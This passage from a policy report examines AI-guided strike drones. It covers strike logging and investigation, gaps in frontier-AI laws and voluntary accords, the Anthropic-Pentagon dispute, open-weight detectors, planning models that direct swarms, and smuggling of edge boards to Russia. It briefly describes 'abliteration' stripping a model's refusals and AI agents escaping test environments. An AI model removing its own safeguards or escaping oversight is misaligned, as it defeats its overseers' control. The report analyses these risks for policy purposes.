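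Records from the last seconds of a flight are harder to save. Scaleout's drone writes each detection to an onboard database and forwards the records when a link is available. This works well for a drone that drops a charge and flies home, but a one-way drone whose link is jammed until impact will lose any records it has not yet sent.

A better time to send the evidence is when the drone selects its target. Portable jammers in Ukraine reach about 200 to 300 meters, so a drone that picks a truck from 500 meters away may still have a link. It could send one small picture with the bounding box, class, confidence score and estimated position. Scaleout lists the class, box, confidence and time for each detection, but the picture is essential because nobody can tell from an entry such as "radar vehicle, 0.89" whether the object was a radar vehicle.

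An army could also fit protected recorders to a random sample of its drones. Recorders on 1 in 20 of 10,000 drones would provide evidence from up to 500 strikes. If all 500 were recorded and none was wrong, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of wrong engagements would be 0.6 percent. Losing many of the recorders would weaken that result, especially if they survived more often in some kinds of strike than in others.

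Wreckage fills part of the gap, as the missing antenna and the readable code did in Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators also examined wrecks from several other attacks. Finding the same code in several wrecks is good evidence of what Russia built, but it can't show what a particular drone did in a particular attack.

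### Model error or human choice?

If a drone hit a civilian van, an investigator would first establish which mode the drone was in, then compare the human orders with what the software recorded.

| What the records contain | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The operator marked the van | Operator's choice or mistake |
| The operator marked a truck, and the box later moved to the van | Tracker error |
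| Nobody marked a target, and the model labeled the van a military truck | Model error |
| The model correctly labeled the van, and vans were on the target list | Commander's choice |
| The model was right about a truck, but the drone hit the van beside it | Guidance error |
| The van stood outside the marked area, but the estimated position was inside | Navigation error, perhaps with a model error too |

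The investigator can test the suspected cause by running the saved pictures through the model again. Hobbs and colleagues note that a trained control network typically gives the same output for identical inputs, and the same is largely true of a detector whose parameters don't change in flight. If the same version on the same computer again labels the van a military truck, that is strong evidence of a model error. A different version may label the van correctly even if the original model was at fault, so the investigator needs the hash to confirm that the versions match.

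Federated learning makes it harder to find out why the model was wrong, because the training pictures stay with the units that took them. An investigator who traces the error to one unit's faulty update would still need access to that unit's pictures, so an army should require its units to keep them.

A model error also doesn't clear the people involved of responsibility. If a weapon was approved for use over summer roads and the commander launched it over snow, the commander chose to rely on a model untested in those conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unpredictability of autonomous agents, including weapons, is part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse whoever deploys them. It proposes a register that ties each system to an identified legal person, and a way to revoke the system's authority. The register would help an investigator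 find who is responsible, but revocation would do little to stop a drone that has already lost its communications link.

### Who has to report a wrong strike?

The laws of war require violations by people to be reported and investigated, but not malfunctions. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to make commanders report breaches to the authorities, and the Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches. A commander who believes that a strike resulted from a software error may see no breach to report.

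No treaty requires an autonomous weapon to keep a log. The closest American rule is a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires continuous monitoring of how AI-enabled capabilities perform in operation. The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software".

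That wording fits AI tools that write code better than it fits a detector inside a drone. The rule that a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions also fits those tools better, because retraining changes a model's parameters without anyone writing new code. The monitoring duty is broader, but an army can't measure errors it never learns about, and the instruction, as Harper describes it, doesn't require anyone to investigate a wrong strike.

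Public databases don't show how often these weapons fail. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards can collect what newspapers print, but its count includes funding rounds. For example, its entry *UK Startup Develops AI for Autonomous Military Drone Teams* (2026) is about a company that had raised $2.1 million.

Civil aviation has a much better system for learning from accidents. International rules require larger airliners to carry flight recorders, and states to investigate accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. Those rules don't cover military aircraft, but armies could copy the method. Crews should be able to report a near miss, such as a drone that locked onto a tractor before the operator stopped it, without losing equipment or being punished for an honest mistake. Prosecutors would still handle deliberate attacks on civilians.

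### Tamper protection and outside inspection

Ukraine's investigators could read the target list, the best evidence from Zaporizhzhia, because the Russians left a computer unencrypted. But armies have good reasons to encrypt. An enemy who can read a captured model can search for patterns that fool it, and a readable flight log may reveal the launch site.

Tamper protection can also make a weapon safer. If the computer loads only models and settings that an authorized tester has signed, a crew can't widen the marked area or install an unreviewed update. A policy such as Azov's, which reserves the decision to strike for the operator, would then become a limit that a local commander couldn't remove. But if signing takes weeks, crews will probably replace the protected module with one they can change.

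Armies should therefore encrypt the drone's computer but keep evidence elsewhere. A testing office outside the unit could hold the decryption keys and a copy of every fielded software version, so that its inspectors could match a recovered computer to the right copy. If the logs were signed, inspectors could also tell whether anyone had edited them. These measures would help a state that wants to investigate its own strikes, but foreign investigators would still need the owner's cooperation. Russia, for example, is very unlikely to give Ukraine a key.

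## Do safety rules for frontier AI cover these weapons?

None of the main safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would apply to the hypothetical truck-hunting drone. The table shows whether each set of rules excludes the drone because of the rules' scope, the amount of computation used in training, the developer's size or the type of harm.

| Rules | Scope | Training computation | Developer's size | Type of harm |
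|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes: military use is exempt | Yes, for the frontier rules: presumption starts above 10²⁵ operations | No | No: the Act covers risks to health and safety |
| California's SB 53 | Yes: general-purpose models only | Yes: more than 10²⁶ operations | Partly: the heaviest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, for an ordinary strike: more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
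| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Yes: general-purpose models only | Yes: more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, for smaller firms: $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, for an ordinary strike: mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes: frontier models only | No figure | No figure, but only six companies signed | Largely: it names cyber, biological and chemical risks |
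| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes: frontier models only | No figure | No figure | Largely: it stresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Company safety frameworks | Yes: the company's own frontier models only | No common figure | Only firms that adopt a framework | Largely: similar dangers |

A single "yes" is enough to exclude the drone, and every row has one in the first column. Lowering a compute threshold or a revenue limit would therefore not be enough to bring the drone under any of these rules.

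### The military exclusion in EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption applies to private companies as well as armies. The European Commission summarizes it as covering systems "exclusively designed" for those purposes, but the law is broader because it also exempts systems based on how people use them.

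That difference matters for small models, many of which start out as civilian software. An army could take a detector built for traffic monitoring, retrain it on military trucks and install it in the truck hunter. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by DATUREX, the Act doesn't cover such a system once someone uses it for military purposes, whether or not it has been modified, though it would still cover the traffic version. A company that sold the same visual navigation module to crop surveyors and to an army would have to follow the Act only for the surveyors' version.

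A strike drone in a war clearly falls on the military side of the boundary, but the boundary is harder to draw for police and border guards. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exception. This could matter for a drone that looks for people crossing a border.

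The exclusion covers AI systems, but the Act's frontier rules apply to models, which are parts of systems. A company that sells a large general-purpose model in Europe therefore seems to keep its duties for that model even if an army also uses it. Those duties would not apply to the detector in the truck hunter in any case. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* defines when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the category with the strictest rules. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure.

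But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the definition in Springlex's *Annex XIII*. A detector that draws boxes around two models of truck has one task, so the Commission couldn't designate it regardless of how many people it might kill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text still has the 10²⁵ figure.

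### Three million times below the threshold

Training a small detector takes very little computation by the standards of frontier AI. A rough estimate is

training operations = operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes.

Suppose the detector needs 30 billion operations to process one image. Training roughly triples that, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the image. Suppose it trains on 118,000 images, about the size of a public collection of everyday photographs that many detectors learn from, and sees each one 300 times. The total is

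30 × 10⁹ × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The EU threshold is about 3.1 million times this amount, and California's is about 31 million times. A graphics card that sustained 20 trillion operations a second would finish the computation in under two days.

A developer could reasonably count the computation from more than one training run. The Act's explanatory text, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The table adds some of this computation, assuming that an image generator needs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per picture.

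| What the developer counts | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 million times below |
| One run plus 100,000 synthetic pictures | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 33,000 times below |
| A full run every two weeks for ten years | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 times below |
| One run plus the training of a large model that it copies | More than 10²⁵, if the large model took that much | Above |

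The last row involves distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's answers. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission counts the larger model's computation toward the smaller model's total, so that a company can't escape the rules by releasing a compressed version. This makes sense for a smaller chatbot, which can still do most of what the original does. But a truck detector that learned from a large vision model keeps only one of its skills, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model, even if its total reached 10²⁵ operations. The military exclusion would apply anyway.

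The Commission may change the threshold, but lowering it far enough to include the detector would also bring in fruit counters, traffic cameras and many student projects. Training computation is a rough measure of how many things a model can do, but it is almost no help in judging how dangerous a narrow model is, since the same detector could count trucks for a road planner or guide a warhead to a truck.

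### What the American and voluntary rules cover

California's SB 53 would not cover a drone swarm that killed 60 people at a bus station, because the swarm's detectors fall below the law's compute threshold for frontier models. The attack might otherwise fit one of the catastrophes the law lists, in which an AI model acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which would rule out the swarm if an American military service flew it lawfully.

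New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law after its sponsors and the governor agreed on amendments. The largest arms makers exceed its revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but the law would cover them only if they had trained a frontier model.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page White House accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. President Trump called it morally binding, but it isn't a law. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted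 several of these practices.

NVIDIA, one of the signatories, makes the computer that Ukrainian investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which could apply to chip makers as well as model developers. But the accord's four sets of controls concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, so NVIDIA's signature adds no check on who buys its small boards.

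The Paris Call uses broader language. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from growing autonomy. The Dutch government's copy, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists as signatories nine companies and nine heads of state or government, including those of Britain, France and Norway. The copy from the French host, published by the Élysée, is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

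A drone that selects its own target is autonomous, but the Call's remedies wouldn't suit it even if the signatories extended them to drones. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but nobody can shut down a detector on a drone whose link is jammed.

Company safety frameworks have the same focus. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, test whether their frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or speed up AI research. These tests make sense for a model that can write code and explain chemistry. A model that only detects trucks would pass them all, but they wouldn't measure how often it mistakes a bus for a truck.

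### Is the exclusion sound?

One argument for leaving these weapons out is that frontier rules deal mostly with dangers the developer didn't intend, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist or an agent that escapes its test environment. The truck-hunting drone is meant to be dangerous, and the difficulty is getting it to attack the right object. To check that, testers need to fly it over civilian traffic, not test its model for chemistry knowledge.

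Wood and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They argue that critiques of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, so debates and regulations should address particular systems and their uses rather than "AI" as such. On this view, a rule covering both a chatbot and a seeker would be too vague to help with either.

EU lawmakers also gave a legal reason, recorded in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. Defense policy is subject to public international law, which they considered the more appropriate framework for military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a civilian regulator in Brussels would have had doubtful authority over a Finnish or Polish drone anyway. The regulator would also need secret test data, and publishing much about the training images could help an enemy design better decoys.

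Critics accept most of this but doubt that military law governs weapons well enough to justify leaving them out of the AI Act. Few states are known to review weapons at all, and neither the US directive nor the Geneva draft sets an error rate.

Defenders will find the comparison with civilian products more awkward than the one with frontier models. Besides its frontier rules, the AI Act has a chapter on "high-risk" systems, such as some AI safety components in machinery. Their makers have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and report serious incidents, although the EU has postponed parts of this chapter. Most of these duties would suit a small detector, and none depends on how much computation was used to train it. A European factory could have to report an injury caused by a detector, while an army could put the same detector in a weapon without any comparable duty to report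 a wrong strike.

An army at war can't work like a factory, and the law of war already binds it. But logs, independent test pictures and incident reports are compatible with that law, and British and American test rules already require some of them. The strongest objection to extending civilian law is that new rules would mostly bind states that were already more careful. Russia wouldn't obey an EU regulation, and outsiders can't check whether it fulfills its existing duties under Article 36.

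On balance, excluding these weapons from frontier AI rules is sound, but military review of them is weak. Making the truck-hunting weapon follow SB 53 would produce paperwork about the wrong dangers. Requiring armies to adopt some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk products, with checks by security-cleared inspectors, would address the errors that testers can measure. A detector plainly isn't frontier AI, and this approach would avoid a dispute over whether it is.

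### Company limits and the Anthropic dispute

An AI company can restrict military use through its contracts, even where the law doesn't. In February 2026, such restrictions led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Tan writes that the dispute was partly about the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

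Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defense but argued that frontier models weren't yet reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both had reasonable arguments. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses and shouldn't have to sell it for a job it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses, and that it has its own process for approving autonomous ones. Anthropic's limit would still have restricted the Pentagon more than its own directive did, because the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass this process.

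The dispute has little direct bearing on the truck hunter's onboard model. Claude is far too large for the small computer in a cheap drone, and a developer can train a truck detector without buying anything from a frontier company. The drone could still use the same detector if every such company refused all weapons work.

A limit of this kind matters more if a large model on the ground helps direct the weapons, but then the contract has to define what it rules out. Without a definition, if Claude drafted a mission file, a human approved it, and the drone later chose which truck to attack, it would be unclear whether the Pentagon had used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. Tan argues that imprecise language prevents companies and citizens from understanding the consequences of the positions they take. A useful contract would specify which steps the model may perform and which a person has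 to perform.

A limit set by one supplier also has little effect when a buyer has alternatives. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Companies also relax their own limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

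### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and use it without a contract. Several popular families of small detectors are available this way. A drone maker can download one, train it further on combat video and run it without a connection to the developer, who may never learn of it. License terms may prohibit this, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter an army at war.

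The Paris Call does mention open-weight models, and its signatories acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This is a concern for large language models trained to refuse such requests, but a detector has no refusals to remove. It marks trucks for whoever runs it, and its safeguards, such as the marked area and the time limit, are in the software around it.

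Restricting open detectors would seriously hamper farmers, road planners and rescue teams, and it would come years too late because thousands of copies already exist. Armies have a better case for controlling what they add to these detectors, especially labeled combat video. A general detector can recognize a truck, but training it to tell a particular military truck from a farmer's requires pictures that are harder to find.

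### Small models that learn from large ones

Large models can help train small detectors, as the camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues showed. No safety rule for frontier AI covers this link, because developers test a frontier model for its own dangers and not for the errors it passes on to the detectors it helps train.

Suppose a large vision model labels 50,000 frames of road video to train the truck hunter's detector. It labels most of them correctly but labels nearly every green farm truck as military, and the detector learns the same mistake. If the developer also uses the large model to label the test images, the test will count the detector's mistakes on green farm trucks as correct answers.

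The remedy is to have people label the independent test pictures, or at least a random sample of them. If 40 of 2,000 human labels differ from the large model's, a tester can check whether those 40 have something in common. Random mistakes would only add noise to the training data, but if 35 of the 40 were green farm trucks, the developer would have to correct the labels and retrain the detector.

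A reviewer should therefore ask which large models, and which versions of them, helped make the training pictures, and who checked the output. The answers belong on the data card that American test plans must already include. They may matter again months later, when a developer replaces its model with a version that labels some vehicles differently.

### Large models that direct drones

Frontier AI is most closely linked to these weapons when a large model plans an attack and small models carry it out. Software already does parts of this work. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, radars and social media. Its vision models detect and track objects, and users can ask it questions in plain English. According to Palantir, it can also send automatic alerts when user-defined conditions are met.

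Tan describes a further development that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and execute actions in several steps. Tan warns that the autonomy may then no longer lie mainly in the weapon, because each weapon would be one part of a larger network. A policy written for individual weapons would be hard to apply to such a network.

Suppose a large model on a server reads reconnaissance reports and assigns one vehicle to each of 20 drones. Each drone then follows its assigned vehicle and never chooses another, like a drone with target lock. But if no person selected the vehicles, the system as a whole selects targets autonomously, and a review of the drones alone would miss this.

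Tan gives an example that would be difficult for such an arrangement. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Someone or something then has to decide which tanks in the area belonged to the formation. If the planning model does this, it makes a judgment that the original order left to a person, perhaps without anyone noticing.

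The onboard limits can't catch a planner's mistake either. If the large model misreads a map and includes a village in the marked area, a drone could strike a van there without exceeding its limits or having any fault in its detector, position estimate or timer. The same mistake could affect every drone in the mission, just as a faulty detector affects a whole fleet.

It is unclear who would test a large model that plans strikes. The frontier rules cover the model if its training took enough computation, but they lead its developer to examine cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US test manual excludes generative AI for now. The model could therefore receive a great deal of safety testing but very little on whether it reads maps correctly and chooses the right route.

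This is the best argument for connecting frontier rules with weapons rules. The army's own test program is the sensible place to do that. It should test the planner and the drones together, using old or contradictory reports and maps that show villages close to the road. Developers of large models could help by telling the army about known weaknesses, which signatories of the Paris Call have already committed to disclose.

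### Can export controls stop the computers?

Governments can't easily control a small model, because it fits on a memory card, but they can try to control the computer that runs it. The best-known American chip controls don't cover edge hardware. They apply to chips based on a performance score, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold the US set in 2023 for advanced AI chips is 4,800.

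| Board | Advertised speed at 8 bits | Speed × 8 bits | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, 8 GB | 67 trillion per second | 536 | 11% |
| Fastest board in the Orin range | 275 trillion per second | 2,200 | 46% |

The official figures would be about half of these, because NVIDIA's advertised speeds assume a shortcut that the rule doesn't count, which is skipping zeros. Like the thresholds in AI law, the rule's threshold is meant for large models in data centers.

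Different rules apply to Russia. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US and its allies have banned exports of a wide range of electronics to Russia, including ordinary processors. Shipping an Orin there from the United States requires a license, which the government would be very unlikely to grant for a drone maker. The rules therefore already cover the boards found in Russian drones, but enforcement failed to keep them out.

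Usually, a distributor legally sells boards to a trading company in a place without such a ban, and that company or a later buyer sends them on to Russia. Investigators have traced many other Western chips through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody seems to have published the route of the boards found in Zaporizhzhia, so it isn't known whether they came the same way.

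Shipments of small boards are hard to stop because so few boards are needed. Russia was reportedly launching up to 50 V2U drones a day in May 2025. At that rate it would use about 18,000 boards a year. If each weighed 200 grams in its packaging, the year's supply would weigh less than 4 tonnes and fit in one truck. The same boards go into farm machines, cameras and student robots worldwide, so an order of 500 needn't look suspicious.

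Raising the price of boards might do more than denying them outright. If a board normally costs $250 and smuggling triples the price, 10,000 drones cost an extra $5 million. A state at war can pay that, although the extra $500 per drone is a nuisance for a weapon whose main advantage is its low price. Delays and uncertain supply may hurt a manufacturer more, because software that runs well on one board has to be adapted and retested for another.

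A successful ban could also push Russian developers to Chinese boards or to slower chips like those that probably run Ukraine's cheap lock-on modules. A slower chip may force them to use a smaller detector or a lower resolution, which would make each drone less capable but also more likely to pick the wrong object. An army that tries to spare civilians would then have a reason not to launch it. Russia might launch it anyway, since it sent its experimental drones at gas stations.

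Tighter controls on every buyer would also hurt Ukraine, because its drones use the same boards. It would be better to aim enforcement at the traders who supply Russia. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered modules from intact test drones as well as from the Zaporizhzhia attack. If the serial numbers on such modules are legible, NVIDIA could look up the first buyer, and investigators could trace the sales from there. A distributor whose boards turned up in several wrecks would have to explain who bought them or lose its supply.

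This would make the boards scarcer and more expensive without keeping all of them out. It also wouldn't affect the detectors, which Russian developers already have.
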